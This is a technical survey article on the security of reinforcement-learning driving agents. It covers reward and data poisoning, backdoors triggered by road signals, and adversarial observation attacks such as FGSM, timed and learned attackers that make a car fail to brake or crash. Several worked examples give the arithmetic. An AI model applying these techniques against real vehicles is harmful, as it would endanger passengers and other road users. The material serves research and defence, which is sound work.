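# Security of Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving: Attacks During Training, Attacks After Deployment, and the Defences Against Each

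## How a driving agent is trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and comes to favour the actions that score well. Several companies use it to train software that drives cars. An attacker can interfere with training so that the agent learns bad habits or never learns to drive. An attacker can also mislead the trained agent, for instance by altering its camera images.

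### The decision problem

Picture a car closing on a slower one. Several times a second its software has to choose between braking and keeping its speed. The standard mathematical description of such a choice is the Markov decision process, which Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey led from the University of Cagliari, define by five components:

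- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states. A state is how things stand in the environment, and the example needs three of them: *slow car ahead*, *open road* and *crash*.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the set of actions: *brake* and *keep speed*.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $r(s, a)$, the reward, which scores a single step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

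"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

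The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses a discount factor of 0.99. It makes five decisions a second, so a reward 20 seconds away keeps 37% of its weight, compared with almost none at a discount factor of 0.9.

Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy. The state value $V$ is the return the agent can expect from a state, and the action value $Q$ is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action there and follows the policy afterwards:

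$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let every step on the open road earn 1 point for ever, which makes the value of *open road* $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Braking earns nothing for one step, but the slow car then always turns off and leaves the road open. Keeping speed earns 1 point and an open road nine times in ten. The tenth time it ends in a crash, which costs 100 points and stops the run. Then

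$$Q(\text{slow car}, \text{brake}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

$$Q(\text{slow car}, \text{keep}) = 0.1 \times (-100) + 0.9 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 10) = -1$$

In the state *slow car ahead*, the best policy brakes, which gives the state a value of 9. Under a policy that chooses its action by coin toss, the value is only 4.

Suppose that an attacker reverses the sign of the crash penalty during training. The value of keeping speed rises from −1 to 19, and the agent learns to drive into the car in front, even though the learning algorithm works as designed. After training, an attacker has no rewards to falsify but can falsify what the car observes. A real car has no direct access to the state, so it relies on an observation assembled from sensor data, which may be incomplete or wrong. If the observation shows an open road where there is a slow car, the agent will keep its speed even though its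 policy is intact.

Real reward functions have more terms than this. In *DriveZero* a hard safety event ends the run and brings only a penalty. At every other step the car earns

$$b + \frac{q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5 q_6}{110}$$

Here $b$ is a bonus that the car receives once, for reaching the goal, and is zero at all other steps, and 110 is the number of steps in a full run. The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$ each lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, compliance and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied, the car has to satisfy all six, and an attacker who could hold any one of them at zero would make the whole quality term zero.

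### Where the experience comes from

An agent does not start out knowing $P$ and has to learn from experience. Methods differ in where that experience comes from, which matters for security because that source is often the part of the system an outsider can reach.

On-policy methods learn only from data collected by the current version of the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps using an estimate of $V$, is one such method. The Xiaomi team ran 2,048 simulated worlds on each of 96 graphics processors, updated the policy from those runs, and repeated this 2,400 times with fresh runs. A falsified reward would affect the next update, but PPO soon discards the data that contained it, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect will generally have to keep interfering throughout training.

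Off-policy methods can learn about one policy from steps taken under another, usually that of an older version of the same agent. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, estimates $Q$ with a neural network and picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores past steps in a memory and samples from them repeatedly, so one false record can affect many updates.

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded driving and no new interaction at all. This spares the public a learner's mistakes, though it ties the agent to situations like those in the recordings. An outsider who can edit the files beforehand needs no access to the training run, and the agent gets no chance to discover by driving that a record is false. (Imitation learning also uses recordings, but copies the driver's actions without scoring them.)

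A model-based agent learns or simulates the transition and reward functions and plans with them, so an attacker can also target its forecast of what will happen next. A model-free agent learns from its interactions without such a forecast. Demontis and colleagues observe that developers of highly automated cars tend to favour model-free methods because open traffic is hard to model explicitly.

The boundary between model-free and model-based methods is not always clear in practice. PPO is model-free, but one variant of Xiaomi's agent also uses simulation to look ahead while it drives. It samples up to 64 candidate first actions and scores each by simulating five steps after it and adding the estimated $V$ of the state reached. It replaces the policy's preferred action only if a candidate scores higher by a fixed margin. On nuPlan, a benchmark that scores simulated driving from 0 to 100, this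 raised the average slightly, from 93.01 to 93.57. The value function, normally used only in training, now also affects driving decisions, so an attacker could try to distort its estimates too.

Finally, training may involve one learning agent or several. In single-agent learning, pedestrians and other cars are part of the environment. In multi-agent learning, several agents share the road, each with its own policy. Their goals may be shared, opposed, or a mix of both. Each agent's actions affect the states and rewards of the others, so an attacker who controls one participant can influence another without accessing its software. Where cars coordinate by exchanging positions and intentions, as in a convoy, an attacker can also exploit the messages.

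### From sensors to steering

A conventional design processes information in three stages: perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, reach up to about 200 metres, and cameras typically cover about 100. Planning uses the description to decide what to do, from the choice of roads down to the next few metres of path. Reinforcement-learning policies are usually used at this stage. Control turns the decision into commands for the actuators, which steer, brake and accelerate. Some policies issue these commands directly, while others choose a manoeuvre such as "change lane" and leave the details to fixed routines.

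An end-to-end policy merges the stages, mapping sensor data directly to a path or to driving commands, so training can improve the whole chain at once. This leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect, and Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker may steer the planning by corrupting the perception. For a similar reason, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, rejects a pure end-to-end design. Waymo trains its network as a connected whole but keeps explicit representations of objects and road layouts inside it, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

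Tampering is possible at seven points along the chain and in the training behind it.

| Point | What an attacker can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Signs, road markings, objects by the road | Training or driving |
| Other cars | How a nearby vehicle moves, or the messages it sends | Training or driving |
| Sensor data | The observation on its way to the policy | Training or driving |
| Actuators | The action, after the policy has chosen it | Training or driving |
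| Rewards | The score for a step | Training |
| Recorded data | Stored driving from which the agent learns, or from which developers build its simulated worlds | Before or during training |
| Simulator | The transitions, observations and rewards together | Training |

The simulator is a particular security risk because whoever controls it controls everything the agent experiences, and a malicious supplier could use it to plant hidden behaviour. Even a simulator from an honest supplier is difficult to verify. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi gives its own simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on a testing method Waabi devised, and that other companies do not share similar measurements. Such a score compares driving in simulation with driving on the road, so it would not by itself rule out a fault that appears only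 when a rare signal is present.

### What reinforcement learning does in driving systems today

Most end-to-end systems still learn by imitating human drivers. Recordings contain one outcome per scene and few recoveries from mistakes, so an imitator's small errors can lead it into situations it has never seen. Reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator, where the surrounding traffic responds to the car, lets the agent learn from the consequences of its own errors. However, a large network that works from images needs far too many simulated steps to learn this way.

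Two systems published in 2026 avoid this problem by using a teacher. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a small teacher policy on exact positions and map lines supplied by the simulator. They used self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars, and varied the weights in each copy's reward to get a mixture of cautious and aggressive drivers. They then trained a larger network to reproduce the teacher's trajectories from simple rendered images, and adapted its perception to real camera images. They report benchmark results but no driving on roads.

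Xiaomi's teacher also receives exact positions, and it started from random behaviour in worlds built from 922,703 recorded scenes. It outscored a replay of the recorded human driving in all six nuPlan settings. The margins were between 0.5 and 4 points where the other traffic repeated its recorded movements, and far larger where the traffic could react. The smaller margins are the fairer comparison, because a replay cannot respond to cars that no longer behave as recorded. A camera network trained with the teacher's trajectories alone scored slightly below one that had copied humans (93.61 against 93.92, on another benchmark). It moved ahead, to 94.41, once the team also had the teacher generate trajectories to destinations that the human had not chosen.

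*DriveZero* also reports road use. The team retrained the teacher policy with self-play on Xiaomi's own recordings, put it on a small fleet, and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. The cars were driven by this policy, which received objects and a map from separate modules, and not by the camera-only network.

In both designs, the network that sees camera images never receives a reward and instead learns by imitating a teacher. Poisoned rewards would therefore affect it indirectly, through the teacher's behaviour, while a doctored image would be fed to a network trained by imitation. Most attack experiments use a simpler design, with a single policy trained directly by reinforcement learning.

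Demontis and colleagues cite one reference for their claim that Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning, and the companies' own documents now support the claim. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the company trains its driver in simulation using reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties, and that a "Critic" model evaluates the driving. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a generative simulator for this virtual driving. The Critic also flags poor behaviour on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo says it also uses reinforcement learning, among other techniques, in the onboard layer that checks the driver, so that layer may share some of the driver's weaknesses.

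The evidence about Tesla is thinner. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) says that version 14.3 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which requires an attentive human driver, upgraded "the Reinforcement Learning stage of training". Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European approval, describes the core network as imitating high-quality human driving. Together, these suggest that the network first learns to copy people and is then trained with reinforcement learning, though neither document gives the order. Release notes reproduced on an enthusiasts' site, in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, add that Tesla introduced rewards for "better proactive safety" and took hard training examples from its fleet. If so, what customers' cars encounter on the road can become training data. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts 1.48 million active subscriptions to the software,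 and Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026) reports that a successor began to reach customers on 21 November.

In these documents, neither company names its algorithm, gives its reward function, or says how much of the finished behaviour comes from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Neither company explains how it screens recorded driving for deliberate manipulation before training on it, so an outsider cannot judge how exposed the training is to poisoning.

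## How the attacks are classified

Attackers with the same access to a driving agent can have different goals. Someone who can falsify rewards might try to make the car favour a certain road or to stop it from learning to drive. Demontis and colleagues set out a scheme for recording such differences in December 2022, and have since revised their survey to cover 86 studies.

### The threat model

A threat model is the set of assumptions a designer makes about the attacker. This one classifies each attack by its goal, when it happens, how much the attacker knows, and what the attacker changes or monitors.

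Attackers' goals fall under three kinds of security violation. In an integrity violation, the agent takes an action it should not but otherwise works. For example, a car steers the wrong way in one bend. In an availability violation, the agent never learns its intended task or can no longer perform it. A privacy violation gives the attacker private information about the system or its training data.

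A training-time attack changes what the agent learns. The attacker may alter the data, the rewards or the code of the learning algorithm. A test-time attack targets an agent that has finished training and leaves its policy unchanged. Most attackers interfere with the system, but some only monitor what the agent does.

Demontis and colleagues list six things an attacker may know: the training data, the observations, the learning algorithm, the learned policy, the agent's actions and the rewards. A white-box attacker knows them all, a black-box attacker knows none, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. The grey-box category includes both an attacker who sees the rewards but does not know the algorithm and one who learns everything a few seconds late, after the traffic has changed.

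Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but designers test against it to see how much damage an attack could do. A failed white-box attack is less reassuring than it looks, since a better attack may exist. An attacker without access to the victim's policy can train a surrogate model, prepare the attack on that, and hope it transfers to the victim. Only about a third of the attacks in the 2022 version of the survey were black-box.

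The scheme also records whether the attack is sequential, meaning that it depends on the current or earlier states, so the attacker has to know or predict them. Another field records whether the attacker uses an agent, which could be a surrogate or another road user. The remaining fields record whether the victim learns on-policy, off-policy or offline, whether it models its environment, and whether it shares the road with other learning agents. A designer can use these details about the victim to look up attacks on similar systems.

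### Seven goals

Three of the goals need no access to training. An attacker may want to bring about a chosen state, for instance by making a car turn the wrong way in a bend so that it hits the guardrail. An attacker with no particular outcome in mind may want to minimise the return. In the earlier example of the slow car, showing the agent an open road serves both purposes, because keeping its speed lowers the expected return and may end in a crash. Luring a robotaxi into a particular side street may achieve only the first goal, since the detour might barely reduce the car's reward. A designer who watched only for falling returns could therefore miss the attack.

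The other test-time goal is to steal the model by watching what the agent does and copying its policy. A competitor could record how a robotaxi responds to traffic and train a network to respond in the same way. Some attackers want accuracy, meaning a copy that drives at least as well as the original. Others want fidelity, meaning a copy that behaves like the original, including its mistakes. Fidelity would matter more to an attacker who needs a surrogate for preparing further attacks.

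During training, an attacker can teach the agent a specific policy, such as driving every passenger past a certain shopping centre. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from learning the intended policy has an easier task, because any policy that makes the car drive badly achieves this.

The remaining goals leave most of the driving intact. A car with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, a signal that the attacker linked to bad behaviour during training. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Targeted poisoning teaches bad behaviour only in certain states, so a car might always leave roundabouts by the wrong exit but drive well everywhere else. The backdoor works only if someone puts the sticker on the sign, whereas targeted poisoning needs no further action after training because the roundabouts already exist. However, the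 attacker then can't control when the car misbehaves.

Demontis and colleagues arrange the goals by violation as follows.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test time | Reach a chosen state; minimise the return | – | Steal the model |
| Training time | Plant a backdoor; teach bad behaviour only in certain states | Teach the attacker's policy; prevent the intended policy | – |

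An attack may be possible even if its cell is empty. For example, researchers have slowed down classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, by feeding them "sponge" inputs that take unusually long to process. In 2022, Demontis and colleagues suggested adapting this attack to reinforcement learning. In a car, such an attack would compromise availability by delaying the car's reactions.

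### From classifiers to driving agents

Most of the attacks in the table were used against classifiers before they were used against reinforcement learning. Researchers described how to disguise spam from a filter in 2004 and 2005, and the first comparable attacks on trained reinforcement-learning agents followed in 2017. The first attack on an agent's training also came in 2017, five years after a similar attack on a support vector machine, a kind of classifier. Targeted poisoning and backdoors, both dating from 2017, reached reinforcement learning faster, in 2018 and 2020. Model stealing began with classifiers in 2016 and reached reinforcement learning in 2021. As of 2022, Demontis and colleagues knew of no attempt to reconstruct an agent's training data from its behaviour, or to find out whether a given recording was part of that data, although both attacks existed for classifiers.

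An attack on a classifier succeeds when the answer is wrong, but success is harder to define for an attack on a driving agent, which keeps making decisions and may recover. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the roads of a driving simulator to make a car leave its lane. They first looked for lines that pushed the sum of the steering angles as far as possible to one side. This worked badly on a straight road because the car swerved and then steered back, so the sum was much the same as in a run without lines. They had more success when they measured how far the steering differed at each moment from the steering in a run without lines.

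### Two attacks, field by field

The painted lines and a backdoor aimed at traffic are both good tests of the scheme. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) retrained a controller, built to dissolve traffic jams by driving one car, to misbehave when nearby cars had certain positions and speeds. Depending on the version, the car then caused a jam or ran into the vehicle in front, a crash that could be the basis for an insurance claim. The entries below follow the two papers themselves.

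| Field | Wang and colleagues | Boloor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Plant a backdoor | Make the car leave its lane, or take a turn of the attacker's choice |
| Violation | Integrity | Integrity |
| Time | Training, with the trigger shown later on the road | Test |
| What the attacker changes | Training examples, then the movement of a nearby car | The road surface |
| Knowledge | Holds the trained controller and genuine data | Sees the car's steering and position in simulated runs |
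| Attacker's agent | A car in the traffic | None |
| Victim | One car, trained off-policy | Two networks, one trained by imitation and one on-policy |

Some of these entries differ from the survey's. In the 2022 version, Demontis and colleagues list the backdoor as a black-box attack that changes rewards, but Wang and colleagues left the rewards unchanged. They collected ordinary observations together with the actions that the clean controller chose for them, added trigger observations paired with harmful accelerations, and retrained the controller on the mixture. In their threat model, the attacker supplies the finished controller to the user. An attacker who can retrain the network has almost complete access to it, so the attack is not black-box. A designer who relied on the survey's entry might protect the reward signal but fail to check the controller's supplier.

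The revised survey also marks this attack as multi-agent, although its stated definition counts only reinforcement-learning agents, not human drivers. The experiments used one learning car among simulated human drivers, so the system is single-agent by that definition.

The painted lines raise a different problem with the knowledge field. The labels white, grey and black describe what the attacker knows, but convey little about whether the attacker can run the victim repeatedly. Demontis and colleagues do not count the painted lines among the black-box attacks on driving, yet Boloor and colleagues took nothing from inside the network. They tried a pattern in the simulator, looked at where the car went, and tried again, up to 1,000 times in one comparison. This required a copy of the victim that they could run as often as they liked. An attacker without such a copy could not search in this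 way, and would have to hope that lines found on a surrogate also worked on the real car.

The lines also do not fit a single goal. The search for them tried to make the steering as abnormal as possible, which is not quite the same as minimising the return, because it never used the reward. In a separate experiment, Boloor and colleagues tried to make the car take a chosen wrong turn without any accident or traffic violation, which clearly belongs under reaching a chosen state. The highest success rate was 25.9%, and no attempt succeeded in turning the car left when it should have gone straight on.

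This second experiment tested only the network trained to imitate human drivers. In the first experiment, the lines caused more violations when the reinforcement-learning network was driving, but the team focused on the imitation-learning network because it drove better when not under attack. The paper therefore offers some evidence that painted lines can push a reinforcement-learning agent off course, but none that they can steer it along a chosen path.

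### When a wrong task counts as no task

Demontis and colleagues classify teaching an agent the attacker's policy as an attack on availability, because an agent that has learned some other task no longer performs its own. This is the least convincing entry in the table of goals. The agent performs the wrong task reliably, which is closer to what most people would call a loss of integrity. In a toy example that the survey cites, falsified rewards taught a car to take a worse route, but it still reached its destination.

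An availability attack can go unnoticed in testing. A car that has never learned to drive will probably fail its first trial and be kept off the road, but one that has learned the attacker's policy may well pass if the trial measures crashes and comfort while the attacker wants to influence the route.

For training-time attacks, the availability and integrity columns in effect separate attacks by how much of the driving they change. Availability attacks alter the whole policy, while integrity attacks alter it only in certain states or when a trigger appears. The test-time row does not follow this rule. An attack that minimised the return at every step counts as an integrity violation, even though it could leave a car as useless as failed training would. The 2022 version lists minimising the return twice, under integrity at test time and under availability at training time. The classification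 would be clearer if it recorded separately how much of the driving an attack affects and whether the attacker chooses the resulting behaviour.

### Sorting by the part under attack

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether the attacker disturbs the state, the action, the reward or the model. The state category covers both the agent's observations and the environment. The paper's summary table also separates training-time from test-time attacks and white-box from black-box attacks. Its "Attack Objective" column lists the same four categories, so the table doesn't show the attacker's purpose.

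As a result, attacks with little in common end up in the same category. Wu and colleagues discuss MARNet, a backdoor for teams of cooperating agents, under manipulated observations, alongside attacks that slightly alter what a trained agent sees. MARNet's backdoor is in the policy before the agents are deployed, while the other attacks target a sound policy. Checking where a policy came from might reveal the backdoor but would not prevent the other attacks.

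Wu and colleagues define the model category as interference with a model's structure, parameters or weights, but all three studies they describe under it are about copying a policy, and none alters the victim's network. In one, the attacker trains a copy to imitate the victim and uses it to prepare false observations. These work better against the victim when the copy has learned from more demonstrations. Demontis and colleagues would classify this copying as stealing the model through monitoring alone. Wu and colleagues' reward category includes ReLara, a method for helping agents learn when rewards are rare, which is not an attack.

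Sorting attacks by part suits an engineer who is responsible for one component, such as the link to the brakes, and wants to know what could go wrong there. It works less well for an attack that involves several parts. The painted lines fit under the state, but the traffic backdoor could go in any of three categories because its trigger is in the state, its harmful instruction is in the action, and the attacker retrains the model.

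Demontis and colleagues' scheme is the more useful of the two for a designer, despite the doubtful entries, because it records the goal and the point of interference separately. But "changes the observation" covers both a hacked camera feed and false messages from another car, and a defence against one may not help with the other. Neither scheme records the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. An attack that shifts every pixel by a barely visible amount could have the same entries as one that replaces the whole image.

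## Attacks that falsify what a trained agent observes

An attacker who can change a car's observations by any amount can show it an empty road. Most research assumes a weaker attacker, who must stay within a perturbation budget ε so that the false observation remains plausible. This attacker must find the most harmful small change within that budget and the best moment to make it.

### How a small change flips a decision

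Suppose a car's network has two inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the gap $d$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $v$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the difference between the two action values be linear:

$$f(d,v) = Q(\text{brake}) - Q(\text{keep speed}) = 0.5 - 4d + 3v$$

The car brakes whenever this margin is positive. At a gap of 0.40 and a closing speed of 0.45, the margin is $0.5 - 1.6 + 1.35 = 0.25$, so it brakes.

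The attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants the margin as low as possible. Write $x$ for the inputs and $\delta$ for the change. For small changes,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Each input has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. Where the slope is positive, the attacker lowers the input by the full ε, and where it is negative, the attacker raises it by the full ε:

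$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \text{which lowers } f \text{ by } \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first developed against image classifiers. In the example, the slopes are −4 for the gap and 3 for the closing speed. With ε = 0.05, the attacker raises the gap to 0.45 and lowers the closing speed to 0.40. The margin falls by $0.05 \times 7 = 0.35$, to −0.10, and the car does not brake. If a gap input of 1 stands for 100 metres and a speed input of 1 stands for 20 metres per second, the network receives a gap of 45 metres closing at 8 metres per second, while the true gap is 40 metres closing at 9 metres per second.

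Random errors of the same size are less dangerous, because of the four ways to shift both inputs up or down by 0.05, only this one stops the car from braking. The damage also grows with the number of inputs, since every slope adds to the total. An agent that plays video games from four images of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If the slopes averaged only 0.001 in size, changing every pixel by 0.007 of its range, which is less than two of a screen's 256 brightness levels, would move the margin by about 0.2.

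In a real network the gradient changes with the input, so a single large step can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the closely related basic iterative method take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and keep the total change within the budget. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. All of these methods need gradients, which the attacker can get only from the victim's network or a surrogate.

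### Choosing the moment

Unlike a classifier, the car in the example decides again 0.2 seconds later, when the gap has shrunk by 1.8 metres and the margin in favour of braking has grown. The same attack works again at 38.2 metres but fails at 36.4 metres, where the true margin is 0.39 and the attacker can remove only 0.35. The car brakes 0.4 seconds late, with plenty of room left. To cause a crash within this budget, the attacker has to attack at a moment when a short delay matters, or lead the car into such a moment through a series of small errors.

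Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a run of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ choices of when to attack, or more than a billion for 30 steps. Another team had just applied FGSM to game-playing agents at every step. Lin and colleagues thought this wasteful and easy to detect, and proposed two alternatives.

Their strategically timed attack strikes only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another:

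$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \;\geq\; \beta$$

The attacker sets the threshold β, and a higher threshold means fewer attacks. A DQN produces action values rather than probabilities, so the attacker first converts them into probabilities by weighting each action in proportion to $e^{Q}$. In the first example of a slow car, with action values of 9 and −1, the preference is almost 1, so the attacker would act. The margin of 0.25 above gives a preference of only 0.12, so the attacker would probably wait. The attack itself uses Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent take its least preferred action. On five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step, while altering a quarter of the steps on average.

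The enchanting attack tries to lead the agent to a chosen state. The attacker trains a model to predict future video frames, samples 2,000 sequences of actions, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples again around those. The attacker then shows the agent a false image that induces the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in the two games with several randomly moving enemies, because the predictions were less accurate. Road traffic would probably cause a similar problem. The targets were states that a random sequence of actions had already reached, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could cause a particular disaster.

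Neither of these experiments involved driving. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a successor on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their critical-point attack also predicts the future, but uses the prediction to decide when to strike. At each step the attacker predicts where the car will be $M$ steps later if left alone, and where it would be after each possible attack. A danger function $T$, which the attacker has to design for the task, scores both outcomes. The attack goes ahead if

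$$\left|\,T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\,\right| > \Delta$$

where $s'$ is the predicted state after the attack. In TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the middle of the track, and the attacker compared 200 steering angles by their effect three steps later. One false observation was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The strategically timed attack needed about 80, a fifth of the run, to do similar damage.

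The critical-point attack tended to strike near a corner, where the car was unstable. The timed attack often struck on the straight, where the agent had a strong preference among actions because it was earning a lot of reward, but also had room to recover. The strength of the agent's preference is evidently a poor guide to danger. The comparison favours the single-step critical-point attack in one respect. Sun and colleagues' optimisation problem limits the number of attacked steps but not the size of each change, and a single, possibly large, steering error is a different threat from a barely visible one.

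In their other method, the antagonist attack, a second agent learns by trial and error when to attack and which wrong action to induce, so the method needs no hand-made danger function. The second agent's reward is the negative of the victim's. The attack needed to target three steps in two Atari games and between one and five steps on four simulated robots. The team did not test it on driving.

### Finding the strongest attack

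The antagonist attack works because choosing a series of false observations is a decision problem that reinforcement learning can solve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. This model has the usual five components and a sixth, the set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show in place of each state $s$. In the braking example, $B(s)$ would contain every pair of inputs within 0.05 of the true ones.

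The victim's policy stays fixed. Its value under the strongest attacker, $\tilde V$, then satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

The agent chooses its action from the false observation $\hat s$, but the result of that action depends on the true state $s$. In the slow-car example, suppose the attacker can show *open road* in place of *slow car ahead* but can change nothing else. With a truthful observation the car brakes, which is worth 9, and with a false one it keeps its speed, which is worth −1, so the minimum is −1. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess at $\tilde V$ leads to the true worst case.

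For the attacker, choosing false observations is an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's action is the false observation, the reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the victim's fixed policy is part of the environment. An attacker can therefore use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to Demontis and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere trained an attacker this way, using an algorithm for continuous actions.

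An attacker trained this way can beat a greedy one, which does as much harm as possible at each step without planning ahead. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance, and braking for no reason would lose it 1 point immediately, while speeding up would gain it an extra half point. A greedy attacker makes the car brake, which widens the gap. An attacker that plans ahead makes it speed up, waits until the gap is too short for stopping, and then hides the fact that the car ahead is slowing down. Choosing the first move by its action value $Q$ would not necessarily help the greedy attacker, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will follow its own policy undisturbed from the next step on. Speeding up therefore looks almost harmless if the car would soon correct it.

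Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, measured the difference on four simulated robots trained with PPO to hop, walk or run. Every attack on a given robot had the same small limit on how far it could change each input, between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the robot. The table gives the average reward per episode.

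| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Surrogate attack | Best earlier white-box attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

The earlier attack brought the last two robots almost to a standstill, while the learned attacker made them run backwards, away from their goal, which takes planning. On the first two robots, the learned attacker's advantage was small. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their attacker because a neural network only approximates the strongest attack, and a better-trained one might do more damage.

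A small grid world in the same paper shows that the problem is not limited to neural networks. The agent's policy was an exact table with no approximation error, yet an attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made it run into a trap repeatedly and never reach its target. A policy that is optimal under true observations can still fail when those observations are falsified.

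Learning the attack directly becomes impractical when the observations are images, because the attacker has to learn to produce thousands of pixel values at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the work in two. Showing the agent a false state $\hat s$ has the same effect as replacing its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$, and a policy for an Atari game has at most 18 actions. So a "director" learns by reinforcement learning in which direction to push the action probabilities, and an "actor" uses gradients to find the image that pushes them furthest that way.

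The division need not weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to find that direction. They report that the method beat earlier attacks on Atari games and simulated robots. It requires white-box access, whereas the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues only has to run the victim and observe the results. Both teams built their attackers partly to train more robust agents against them.

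### Sparse attacks on simulated traffic

The best evidence on timing in ordinary traffic comes from two studies by a group at Beijing Jiaotong University. The first, *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), used the traffic simulator SUMO to attack cars turning left across traffic at a junction without lights. The agent controlled only the car's acceleration. It observed the car's speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles, so the attacker falsified a short list of numbers, not camera images.

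Fan and colleagues' attacker, trained with PPO, works much like the antagonist. At each step it receives the traffic situation, the acceleration the car is about to choose and the number of attacks it has left. It decides whether to attack and which acceleration to induce, and FGSM or PGD computes the false observation. It differs mainly in its reward, which it receives only for collisions. The car earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 1 point for a collision, so an attacker that minimised the car's return would do best to keep it standing still. Under attack, the cars generally drove slightly faster than usual before they crashed, and they still collected more than half of their normal return.

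The table shows the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision when the attacker used FGSM, with the average number of attacked steps in brackets. A run lasted at most 30 steps. SAC and TD3 are off-policy algorithms, and FNI-RL is a method designed for safe driving.

| Training method | No attack | Attack at every step | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
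| TD3 | 20% | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

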